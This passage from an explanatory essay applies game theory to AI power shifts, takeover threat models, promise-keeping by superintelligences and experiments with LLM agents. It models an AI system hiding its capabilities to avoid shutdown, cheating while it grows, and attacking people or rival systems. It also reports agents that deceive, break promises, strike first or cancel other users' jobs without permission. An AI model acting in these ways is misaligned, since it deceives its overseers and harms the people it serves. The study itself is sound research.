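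Lee and Cotra disagreed mainly about physical work. Lee doubted that robots would soon match human hands or run for years without expensive repairs. He also thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know isn't written down. Cotra replied that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on such unwritten knowledge, and that a capable enough system could work out the rest by trial and error.

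A dominant system could keep running without most of humanity well before it was fully self-sufficient. Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, around one percent of the world's population or less. Cotra and Lee also discussed an intermediate stage in which AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before AI can do without people, although it would still take tens of millions of workers. They wouldn't need special skills, so the system could replace anyone who refused. About 99 percent of humanity might then have to refuse to work in order to stop it.

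## Agreements made while the balance of power is changing

Forecasts of when AI could do without people matter well before that date. An AI system that can't get away with cheating today may expect to get away with it in ten years. People who expect to lose control over such a system have a reason to use their power while they still have it. Two AI developers, or two countries, face the same problem when one of them is gaining power faster than the other.

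### When a partner may become too strong to punish

Suppose agents A and B swap computing time under grim trigger, as before, but after each round there is a chance p that A becomes too strong for B to punish. A's past conduct doesn't affect this chance. Once A is dominant, it takes what it wants from B, and it gets the same amount whether or not it kept the agreement. That amount therefore doesn't affect whether A gains by breaking the agreement. By cheating now, A risks only the benefits of cooperating until it becomes dominant.

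With probability 1 − p, B can still punish A in the next round. A therefore gives the next round of cooperation a weight of δ(1 − p) instead of δ, and keeps the agreement for now if

δ(1 − p) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the standard payoffs, the right-hand side is 1/2. At δ = 0.9, A cooperates as long as p is at most about 44 percent. If T is 5 instead of 3, the right-hand side is 3/4 and the limit on p drops to about 17 percent.

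| Payoff from cheating (T) | Highest p at δ = 0.9 | Highest p at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 49% |
| 4 | 26% | 33% |
| 5 | 17% | 24% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |

This matters less the more often the parties deal with each other. A 50 percent chance that A becomes dominant within five years is about 13 percent a year but only 0.04 percent a day, so it would hardly affect daily swaps. An agreement with yearly rounds, such as a promise to hold back a new system until the next annual inspection, would hold at T = 5 but fail at T = 10.

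B's incentive to cooperate also weakens if A will eventually treat B equally badly however B has behaved. B then also weights the next round by δ(1 − p), so the stronger party isn't necessarily the first to cheat. Even when the condition holds, the agreement lasts only until A becomes dominant. A would have a perfect record until then, but B could learn nothing from it about what A will do next.

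The result changes if A's conduct affects its growth. Cheating might speed up that growth, for example if A secretly uses B's computing time to improve itself. Suppose dominance is worth 50 more to A than its other prospects. Cheating that raises the chance of dominance by 2 percentage points then adds 0.9 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.9 to A's gain, which nearly doubles the standard temptation of 1. People could instead let an AI system grow only while it behaves well. This would give the system a stronger reason to behave well while it is growing, but not afterwards.

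The calculation also assumes that nobody knows when the change will come, since a known date would work like a known last round.

### Why the weakening side may attack

Besides stopping trade, B could attack while it is still strong enough. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that such an attack can be rational even when both sides would prefer some peaceful division to a war.

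Suppose two sides share an income of 1 per period, and the winner of a fight keeps all of it from then on. The declining side has a 0.5 probability of winning a fight today, but a 0.1 probability from tomorrow on. Fighting costs each side 0.1, and neither discounts the future.

If there are two periods, the declining side expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9 from fighting today. The rising side can offer it up to all of today's income, which is 1. Tomorrow, the declining side would expect only 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0 from fighting, so the rising side has no reason to offer it anything then. Peace is therefore worth up to 1 to the declining side, which is more than 0.9, so it doesn't attack.

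With three periods, fighting today is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.4 to the declining side. The rising side can again give up 1 today. From tomorrow, the declining side could get only 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting, so the rising side will concede no more than that. The declining side attacks because peace is worth at most 1.1 to it, less than the 1.4 it expects from fighting today.

| Periods | Fighting today | Most that peace can offer |
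|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 1.8 |

The war is wasteful because, with three periods, each side expects 1.4 from fighting when both could have 1.5 without it. But even after receiving all of today's income, the declining side would need another 0.4 later, and it knows that the rising side will hand over only 0.1. A longer future makes this problem worse because the declining side has more future income to lose, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a longer future helps cooperation.

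Fearon's own model has no last period. If the rising side's chance of winning goes from p₁ to p₂ and a war costs the declining side c once, the declining side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

At δ = 0.9 and c = 0.1, a rise from 50 to 56 percent in a single period is enough to make the declining side fight. Neither side has misjudged the other's strength or motives. The declining side fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear a later attack. Fearon sees some of this in Germany's willingness to risk war in 1914, when its leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, but he doubts that this fear alone would have caused the war.

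### How fast and how far power shifts

Whether the two sides can reach a deal depends on how fast power shifts. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.3 tomorrow and reaches 0.1 only in the third period. It could then get 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 by fighting tomorrow, so the rising side would have to give it that much to keep the peace. Peace is now worth up to 1.5 to the declining side, compared with 1.4 from fighting today, so a deal is possible.

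Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. A peaceful deal becomes impossible when the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than the total that fighting would waste. In the three-period example with the sudden shift, the rising side could secure 1.4 by fighting today and 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 by fighting tomorrow. The increase is 0.3 and a war wastes 0.2, so the sides fight. With the gradual shift, the rising side could secure only 1.3 by fighting tomorrow, so they don't fight.

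Powell also considers wars that do lasting damage. If a war destroys 10 percent of all future income, very patient sides fight once the chance of winning shifts by more than about 11 percentage points in one period. If it destroys 30 percent, the shift has to exceed 43 points. Destructive weapons therefore make this kind of attack less attractive, at least if the attacker can't avoid the damage.

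A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate later. If a side wins 60 percent of the time when it strikes first and 40 percent when it strikes second, no peaceful division is stable unless the two sides' combined losses from fighting would equal at least 20 percent of the value of what is at stake. Fearon thinks advantages this decisive are rare among states, and that smaller ones mostly make other disputes harder to settle. A cyberattack that could disable a rival AI system within minutes might be closer to the gunslingers' case.

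Sometimes the parties bargain over the things that give them power. An AI system with more computing power or wider access is more useful but also stronger, so each time people grant it more, they may weaken their position in the next negotiation. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which this process stays peaceful as long as small concessions shift power only slightly. The rising side gains one small concession at a time, and the other side is always barely willing to accept. Such a peace could go badly for people, since they might give up control gradually without reaching a point at which resistance seemed worthwhile.

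As a remedy, Fearon suggests that the rising side hand over some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes did this by letting their rivals make matching gains. In the three-period example with the sudden shift, the rising side could avoid a war by giving away enough strength to raise the declining side's chance of winning tomorrow from 10 percent to 25 percent. A country with the best AI could in principle do the same by sharing chips or models with its rivals. This would work only if the rivals could use them and the leader kept no way to switch them off.

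### Attacking or shutting down a rising AI system

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states. It claims a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because that state couldn't commit to restraint afterwards. If superintelligence quickly made its owner unbeatable, the shift in power would be unusually large and sudden, which is when Powell's condition is hardest to satisfy peacefully.

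When the party gaining power is an AI system, people can shut it down. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this choice as a game in which people either trust an AI system or act against it first. If the system would lose by confronting people, there is an equilibrium in which they trust it and it cooperates. If it would gain or break even, conflict is the only equilibrium.

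*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) shows that people may halt an AI system even though some deal would leave them no worse off and the system better off. It also shows how the threat of a shutdown can encourage deception. Suppose 20 percent of highly capable systems have goals that don't match people's. People lose 10 from running one of these systems and gain 1 from running a highly capable system whose goals do match. They then lose 1.2 on average by running a highly capable system, so they halt any system they know to be highly capable.

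Suppose people let an AI system run if it seems weak, but halt it if it shows that it is capable, which leaves it with nothing. If a capable system values staying in operation at 10, loses 1 by hiding its abilities, and evaluators catch half of the attempts, it gets 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 on average by hiding. The evaluators would have to catch 90 percent of attempts to remove the incentive. A harmless system has at least as strong a reason to hide, because it also cares about the benefits people would lose by halting it. Under this assumption about how people decide, catching a system hiding its abilities is poor evidence that its goals are bad.

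The rising side usually has a reason to keep the peace while it grows. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that Fearon's and Powell's models predict this, but that weak and rising states have sometimes started wars anyway, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. An AI system that expects to become dominant might therefore behave well for years because it is waiting, but people can't count on it to wait.

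### Whether a superintelligence would keep an old promise

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people can't rely on the rising side to keep its word, which would make these agreements harder. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider a young AI system that people could still shut down. It promises that if they let it become superintelligent, it will use a significant share of the universe's resources to build a future they would consider wonderful.

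Yudkowsky and Soares first deny that the system would value keeping its promise for its own sake. People often keep their word even when nobody can punish them. The standard explanation is that a good reputation benefited their ancestors, and a general distaste for cheating evolved more easily than honesty limited to cases where reputation was at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why training an AI system would produce the same general distaste.

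Even a sense of honour often fails to make people keep agreements when power is very unequal. European settlers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, from the settlers' point of view, this was the last round of the game. They also accept that many rulers rewarded their foreign supporters, so the historical record is mixed.

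Their other main argument, which follows from the repeated game, is that keeping the promise would have no practical value to the system once nobody could punish it for breaking it. They also consider a case in which both sides badly need a deal. An AI company knows that a reckless competitor is two months away from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the company's own system. The company's system would gladly bind itself to treat people well if people let it grow in time to prevent this.

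Even if the system could bind itself to an agreement, the company couldn't tell it apart from one that was lying or sincerely mistaken about what it would want when it was more intelligent. The system could offer tools for checking its mind, but people would have to trust the tools. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the company to someone buying a used car for $8,000. If a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, the purchase makes sense only if the car has at least an 80 percent chance of working. But a dealer who notices that the buyer can't tell working cars from broken ones will offer the broken ones.

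An AI system might be willing to keep promises, but only to parties that can recognise a promise-keeper. If people would have released the system whether or not it kept promises, it gained nothing from being a promise-keeper. Yudkowsky and Soares think that two superintelligences could read each other's minds well enough to make deals based on such promises, but that people couldn't take part. A dangerous competitor would make a trustworthy AI system more valuable to people without making it easier to identify.

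The argument about punishment and verification is strong, but the argument about honour is more of a prediction. Much depends on that prediction, because an agent that values keeping its word at all will keep a promise if doing so takes few enough resources. A superintelligence might be able to keep people alive and comfortable with a minute fraction of its resources, so even a weak preference for honesty could be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any such preference to be distorted, so that the system would satisfy it in a way that didn't help people.

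Experiments on current models can't settle whether AI systems will keep their agreements as they become more powerful. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in the known last round of Affonso's tests, but this is consistent with the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who allow that weaker systems may keep their deals. They regard a later, more intelligent version as practically a different person, who needn't feel bound by the earlier version's promises, much as adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

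As with trade on credit, a deal avoids the problem if the side gaining power does its part first, for example by helping to find security flaws today. People then have to keep their own promises, and Yudkowsky and Soares insist that they should. People also have to be able to check the help, since a system clever enough to build safeguards might leave itself a way around them.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

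*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes changing the incentives through law. It argues that people and AI systems with conflicting goals are currently in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by permanently disabling the other. An AI system has little to lose by attacking, since it owns nothing and people may shut it down or retrain it at any time. Under the proposal, AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. The two sides could then make many small trades, and either side would lose future trades by attacking.

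Suppose an AI system without rights gets 2 per round. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, peace is worth 20 in total. If the system attacks people, it gets 80 if it wins and nothing if it loses. With an even chance of winning, an attack is worth 40, so the system attacks. If rights and trade raise its income to 5 per round, peace is worth 50, and it stays peaceful.

This works only while power is roughly balanced. In the example, the system attacks once its chance of winning exceeds 62.5 percent. Salib and Goldstein's model concerns AI systems of moderate power, which people might still defeat. A system that expected to become much stronger could keep its property and wait until it was more likely to win. If people foresaw this, they would be in the position of Fearon's declining side and might attack while they still had an even chance of winning.

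The rights could also speed up the shift of power toward AI systems. An AI system that owns property can save, buy more computing power and run more copies of itself. People could limit how much it may own, but they would have to enforce the limit later, when the system had more to gain by breaking it. The proposal therefore seems most useful for delaying conflict, because it gives an AI system a reason to prefer peace while its behavior still depends on what people can do to it.

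*Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes giving AI systems permanent ownership of their own weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's behavior) and of the computing resources they need to exist. It argues that even a superintelligence would have reason to keep to this arrangement, partly because the same rules would protect it against other AI systems. A system with rivals of similar strength might well value that protection, but a dominant one wouldn't need it, so the argument depends on whether the superintelligence would still have such rivals.

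### Whether several systems would stay in balance

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this the polarity problem. In their basic model, the first powerful AI system prepares an attack on the second, while the second prepares a defence. The attack permanently disables a system that has no defence, and a completed defence stops any attack. If the second system starts later by some lag, the first ends up alone when

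attack time < lag + defence time.

If the second system lags 60 days behind the first, and an attack takes about 6 days to prepare while a defence takes about 3, the first system almost certainly wins. If the lag is only 15 days and an attack takes about 30, the first system's chance of winning is about 0.3 percent. The time the systems take to become powerful doesn't matter if it is the same for both, because it delays the attack and the defence equally.

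In the basic model, the first system always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the systems choose, and find that the leader usually still attacks unless a failed attempt would be very costly. Losing trade or facing retaliation could make failure that costly. They doubt that the two systems could bargain instead because, as in Fearon's argument, the leader could accept the weaker system's concessions and then attack anyway from an even stronger position.

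A balance is more likely with many systems, especially if none of them knows who is ahead. A system that might be behind could be attacked before its own attack is ready, so it has more reason to spend its time on defence. It would also have to defeat every rival to end up alone. If it has an 80 percent chance against each one, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 33 percent chance of defeating five rivals and an 11 percent chance of defeating ten. In practice it would probably do worse, since it would have to divide its resources among the attacks.

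This suggests that openness has mixed effects. If the systems know one another's capabilities, the leader can be more confident about attacking. But Fearon also shows that hidden capabilities can cause wars, because rivals may miscalculate when each has a reason to exaggerate or conceal its strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein can favour uncertainty partly because their systems don't bargain.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with several systems. If each system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single dominant one gives people a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. In a large population, about 10 percent of the systems would share those values, and people might survive as members of a coalition. This assumes that the systems turn out well or badly independently, but developers who use similar training methods may make the same mistakes. Kirk-Giannini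 and Goldstein also warn that people could become casualties of a long conflict between AI systems.

### When a temporary lead lasts

A leader could also outgrow its rivals without attacking them. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two economic blocs, one with a head start in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any work a person can). The leader has better technology, uses it more widely and owns more computing hardware. The follower can catch up by copying and investing, but each of the leader's advantages can increase the others.

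A lead can grow if better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI, a process often called an intelligence explosion. It can also grow without one if wider use improves the technology and better technology leads to wider use. Suppose the gaps in technology and use would each shrink by 20 percent a year on their own. Both gaps grow once the product of the two effects exceeds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A shortage of hardware slows this growth, unless the leader uses its higher income to buy hardware faster than the follower can.

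Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The blocs converged in about 20 percent of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 percent of these extreme cases included an intelligence explosion. A longer head start had little effect on whether the blocs converged, but it made extreme gaps more common. When investment adjusted quickly, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a two-year one.

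Sytsma drew each value at random from a wide range, so these shares aren't forecasts. The range for technological feedback included an intelligence explosion in about five-eighths of the draws. Someone who thought an explosion unlikely would expect far fewer extreme gaps. The model also leaves out war, alliances and any loss of control over the AI systems, and with only two blocs it can't show whether several followers would combine against the leader. A bloc with 100 times its rival's income would probably be hard to punish, but Sytsma distinguishes economic dominance from the power to coerce.

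Even with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap. If military power shifted as gradually, each year's change might be small enough to avoid Fearon's problem and let the two sides keep reaching peaceful deals. But a country could turn an economic lead into a military one suddenly, for example by developing a way to disable its rival's nuclear weapons.

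Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong package of measures, including tight controls on advanced chips, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12 percent of cases with one. Acting earlier raised the 12 percent to about 25 percent. If several countries supplied the chips and the machines that make them, these controls would work only as long as those countries kept up their boycott.

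## How the number of independent agents affects joint restraint

A single member can spoil some agreements, such as a boycott by several chip suppliers, or a promise by ten AI developers to hold back a dangerous system whose release by any one of them would be enough to do the harm. These agreements work differently from a network of trades, in which each agent has a separate bargain with each partner.

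Suppose that each of ten parties has a 95 percent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others. An agent that has a separate bargain with each can expect 9.5 of the ten to hold, and it can drop a partner that cheats. If the ten parties instead share one agreement that fails as soon as anyone cheats, the agreement has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, chance of holding. With 50 parties, the chance is 8 percent. Adding parties therefore makes a joint agreement more fragile, though it can make separate bargains safer because more partners can join a boycott of a cheater.

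### The temptation to take the whole profit

Members may also become more likely to cheat as the group grows. Economists usually show this with sellers who agree to keep prices high. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, considers n firms that make the same product at the same cost. They share a total profit of π per round equally, so each earns π/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole π for one round, and then a price war wipes out everyone's profit for good.

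By keeping the agreement, a firm gets π/n in every round, which is worth π / (n(1 − δ)). By cheating, it gets π once. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The table assumes a total profit of 100 per round.

| Sellers (n) | Gain from cheating once | Loss in each later round | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 67 | 33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
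| 100 | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |

In a larger group, a cheater takes business from more rivals and gives up a smaller share of the later profits. The agreement can hold among at most 1 / (1 − δ) members, which means four members at δ = 0.76 and 20 at δ = 0.95.

Slow detection raises the threshold here too. If the other sellers need k rounds to notice the cheating, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so ten sellers that take five rounds to notice need a δ of 0.98 instead of 0.90. Unequal shares also raise the threshold, because a seller with a share s of the profit needs a δ of at least 1 − s. A seller that gets 2 percent therefore needs 0.98, however few sellers there are. Ivaldi and colleagues caution that unequal shares usually reflect underlying differences, such as in costs, which also make agreement harder.

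The chance that a new competitor will soon destroy the profit also weakens the agreement, in the same way as an expected shift in power. If that chance is 10 percent in each round, five sellers need a δ of 0.89 instead of 0.80 to sustain the agreement. An agreement among AI developers could face the same problem if a country that never signed it were close to catching up.

The formula doesn't apply to every kind of joint restraint. The threshold rises with n because a cheater takes everyone else's business. If each member instead faces the standard payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold stays at 1/2 however many members there are. So a promise by AI developers to hold back a product is more like the sellers' agreement if the first to release it would capture most of the market.

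### The need to trust every member

Even if the threshold stays at 1/2, each member needs more trust in the others as the group grows. Suppose that a single defector reduces the payoff of everyone who cooperated to 0. At δ = 0.76, the chance that all the others cooperate must then be at least 32 percent, the same minimum as for a single partner. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 56 percent likely to cooperate when there are two of them, and 88 percent when there are nine.

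Larger groups may also find it harder to coordinate. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), players had to adjust their guesses to reach a target while seeing only how the whole group was doing. Both people and language models did worse in larger groups, and the effect was often stronger for the models. Some people, but no language models, kept the same guess throughout a game, which left fewer players to coordinate.

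Experiments with sellers suggest that such difficulties can matter more than impatience. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran markets with two to five copies of a small DeepSeek model, each able to see the others' past prices. They prompted the agents to value future profits with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, and tested each group size in ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

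| Sellers | Price above the competitive level | Average rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 36% | 208 |
| 4 | 11% | 542 |
| 5 | 3% | never settled |

According to the formula, up to 20 sellers with a δ of 0.95 should be able to keep prices high. The formula doesn't apply exactly, because a seller that undercut the others in this market would not have won every customer. The agents' written explanations also suggest a coordination problem. Agents in groups of three wrote about staying in line with the others' prices, while those in groups of five wrote about the danger of being undercut. Adding a third seller did not harm the agreement, and prices were higher with three sellers than with two.

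In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups. They asked three small models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to write strategies for three games and turn those strategies into code. In half the prompts they requested a strategy that served the group, and in the other half a selfish one. In one game, players could pay into a fund that doubled the money and divided it equally. In another, the whole group benefited if at least half its members contributed. In the third, players harvested a shared resource that could run out. Players saw how many others had cooperated in the last round but not who, and they couldn't send messages.

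In a simulated population of 512, users then copied the choice of model and attitude of those who had earned more. The table shows how well the groups did after many generations, on a scale from the worst possible total (0 percent) to the best (100 percent).

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Minimum number of contributors | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

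In the shared fund, part of the explanation is that a player's return on its own contribution shrinks as the group grows. A player who pays in 1 gets back 2/n, where n is the group size, so it gets 0.50 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also note that small groups sometimes contain only cooperative agents, which then earn a lot and attract imitators. If half of all users choose a cooperative agent, about one in 16 randomly formed groups of four will contain only such agents, while a group of 64 practically never will.

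Even when all 64 agents sharing the resource used strategies that Google's model had written to serve the group, they got only about halfway to the best possible total. The experiment was designed to rule out reputation, so the results might be better in a market where agents can identify one another.

### Conflict between two agents and among three

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested whether adding a third agent makes peace harder to keep. In each period, every agent chose "attack" or "do nothing". The outcomes were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as defection and doing nothing as cooperation. However, the first attack ended the game, so the victim could not retaliate.

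The experiment used GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Agents played others based on the same model, with 20 games for each model in each condition. No game lasted more than ten periods, but the agents knew this in only one condition.

| Condition (80 games each) | Games that ended in conflict |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents, known last period | 100% |
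| Two agents, public messages | 42.5% |

When the agents knew which period would be the last, all 80 games ended in conflict, as backward induction predicts, and 60 ended in the first period. Even Sonnet, which never attacked in the ordinary two-agent games, attacked in all 20 of its games with a known last period.

Conflict rose from 65 percent of games with two agents to 81.3 percent with three, and most of this rise could come from having one more agent that might attack, even if agents are no more hostile in a group of three. If two independent agents keep the peace in 35 percent of games, each holds back with a probability of √0.35, or about 59 percent. Three such agents would keep the peace in 0.59³, or about 21 percent of games, so conflict would rise to about 79 percent, close to the observed result.

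However, that calculation treats four very different models as if they were the same. The next table repeats it for each model.

| Model | Two agents | Three agents, predicted | Three agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 65% | 71% | 81% |

The predicted average is now only 71 percent, because GPT-5 and Gemini were already fighting in nearly every game and could not fight much more often. The extra agent explains a bit over a third of the increase. Most of the rest comes from Sonnet's six conflicts. Six is a small number, and although Sonnet had no conflicts in 20 two-agent games, its true rate could be as high as about 14 percent. At that rate, we would expect conflict in about 20 percent of its three-agent games.

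The prediction also assumes that agents decide independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model that read nearly the same prompt. If the copies tend to choose alike, a third one adds less conflict than the table predicts, and none if they always make the same choice. The share of agents that attacked is a simpler measure that avoids this problem, because it should stay about the same if a third agent has no effect on the others. It rose from 79 of 160 agents (49 percent) to 149 of 240 (62 percent), so the agents probably did become more hostile. Their written reasoning also referred more often to the need to strike first.

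Correlated choices can also help a joint agreement hold. If ten agents each cooperate with a probability of 95 percent and always choose alike, their agreement holds 95 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if they chose independently. Ten copies of one model may therefore sustain joint restraint more easily than ten models from different developers, though if one copy decides to cheat, the rest probably will too.

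Making the same choice is a drawback when agents need to do different things. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that did best when they spread out over the available resources. Groups based on the model Sol completed an average of 5.1 of eight jobs when all nine prompts contained the same number, and 7.3 when each contained a different number. The agents apparently used the different numbers to split up.

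### What messages add

In the two-agent games, messages reduced the conflict rate from 65 to 42.5 percent. GPT-5 Mini's rate fell by 45 percentage points and Gemini's by 40, but GPT-5's fell by only 5. One GPT-5 agent proposed that either side should announce one period ahead if it wanted to end the peace, so that neither had to fear a surprise.

The content of the messages can't explain most of this drop. The agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, yet the number of conflicts in the first period fell from 51 to 33. The prospect of talking, or the different prompt, may have made them more willing to wait. Mutual attacks fell from 27 to 7, while attacks by one agent on a peaceful partner went from 25 to 27. Messaging therefore seems to have calmed agents that might otherwise have attacked each other, without protecting those that held back. Chupilkin didn't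 test messaging among three agents.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compared pairs of agents with groups of four. All the agents used Google's small Gemma 3 model but were given different instructions. Neutral agents had no hidden motive beyond their own payoff, benevolent agents were told not to exploit anyone, and deceptive agents were told to mislead others for their own benefit. In every round, each agent had a 10 percent chance of doing the opposite of what it had chosen, so the others couldn't be sure whether a defection was deliberate.

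In a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two agents, exchanging messages helped honest agents recover from accidental breakdowns in cooperation. With messages, a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation after both agents had defected rose from 9 to 22 percent. Deceptive agents broke most of their promises to cooperate, but their partners could defect in response. In a simulation where more successful types spread, deceptive agents disappeared from the population when agents could exchange messages.

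The groups of four played a different game. In each round, an agent could harvest apples or clean up waste, and the harvest shrank if too much waste built up. The group needed about two cleaners per round on average, but only harvesters got apples. The table shows what each agent earned per round when one deceptive agent joined three benevolent ones.

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
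| Deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each benevolent agent | 2.14 | 1.38 |

The deceptive agent nearly doubled its earnings by sending messages. In 43 percent of the rounds in which deceptive agents harvested, they promised to clean. The other agents cleaned more often than they did without messages, which kept the apples growing for everyone. They couldn't punish the deceiver by refusing to clean, because they would have lost their own apples too.

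A newcomer that wasn't deceptive didn't benefit in this way. When a neutral agent joined three benevolent ones, messages reduced its earnings from 4.03 to 1.50. The group's total earnings also fell slightly, because the agents cleaned more than they needed to. The experiment used one small model, and its deceptive agents lied because their instructions told them to, so it can't show how often agents would lie without such instructions.

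Other models often break promises without such instructions. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models public promises to keep or break in six one-shot games. The models broke them in 56.6 percent of scenarios, and the rate differed by only about one percentage point between groups of three and five. Even at the same rate, a joint agreement is harder for a larger group to keep. If agents decided independently, every agent would keep its promise 8 percent of the time in a group of three, but only 1.5 percent of the time in a group of five. This comparison is rough because the researchers assigned the promises and some agents broke them to help the group.

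### Punishing one member without punishing all

In the apple game, the agents could only punish the whole group. If they had also traded in pairs, they could have punished just the deceiver by refusing to trade with it.

Suppose ten parties share a joint profit of 100 per round and δ is 0.8, too low to sustain the agreement in a group of this size. A cheater gains 90 at once and loses 10 in every later round. Those later losses are worth 40 today, so it cheats. Now suppose it also has a separate trade with each of the other nine, worth 2 per round to it, and all nine would end those trades if it cheated. It then loses another 9 × 2 × 4 = 72. Its total loss of 112 exceeds the 90 it gains, so the joint agreement holds.

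As with linked markets, the easier bargains support a bargain that would otherwise fail, provided that the other parties can identify the cheater. But punishing the cheater means losing their own profitable trades with it, and a party that does little business with them would have little to lose.

### One agent for everyone

Having fewer independent agents also avoids the difficulty of getting many agents to hold back. Suppose that three users share a computing budget of 100. Anna's job needs 60 and is worth 30 to her. Ben's and Carla's jobs need 50 each and are worth 40 each. If Anna has her own agent and it starts first, she gains 30, but neither of the other jobs fits in the remaining budget. Her agent has no reason to count the 80 that Ben and Carla lose, whereas a single agent serving all three users would run Ben's and Carla's jobs instead of Anna's.

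*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this idea in four simulated settings. Researchers shared a budget for AI use, programmers shared the machines that test code before a release, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups of people ordered food or booked trips together. In one arrangement, a single agent served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The study covered 77 scenarios and up to five models, usually with 20 runs for each scenario and arrangement. The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as a percentage of the best achievable result.

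| | One shared agent | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Code release | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared agent fulfilled it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Most of these failures weren't defections, since the agents had made no agreement to break. Many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent as the groups sharing a budget grew from four to 16. In the food and travel bookings, the agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the special request but read it in time in only 47 to 67 percent of cases.

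OpenAI's and Alibaba's models harmed other users by cancelling or shrinking their jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had a higher total score than runs of the same scenario without it, so a higher total score doesn't prove that the agents treated one another fairly.

Separate agents could do much better with some help. In groups of four and eight with a common budget, they beat the shared agent once a team leader ranked the jobs by value. At the clinic, telling Opus 5's separate agents to book urgent patients the same day and act on everything they heard raised their success rate to 95 percent, above the shared agent's 84 percent. The shared agent might also have improved with these instructions. In the bookings, a rule that blocked the final order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of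 Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46 percent for simply trying again.

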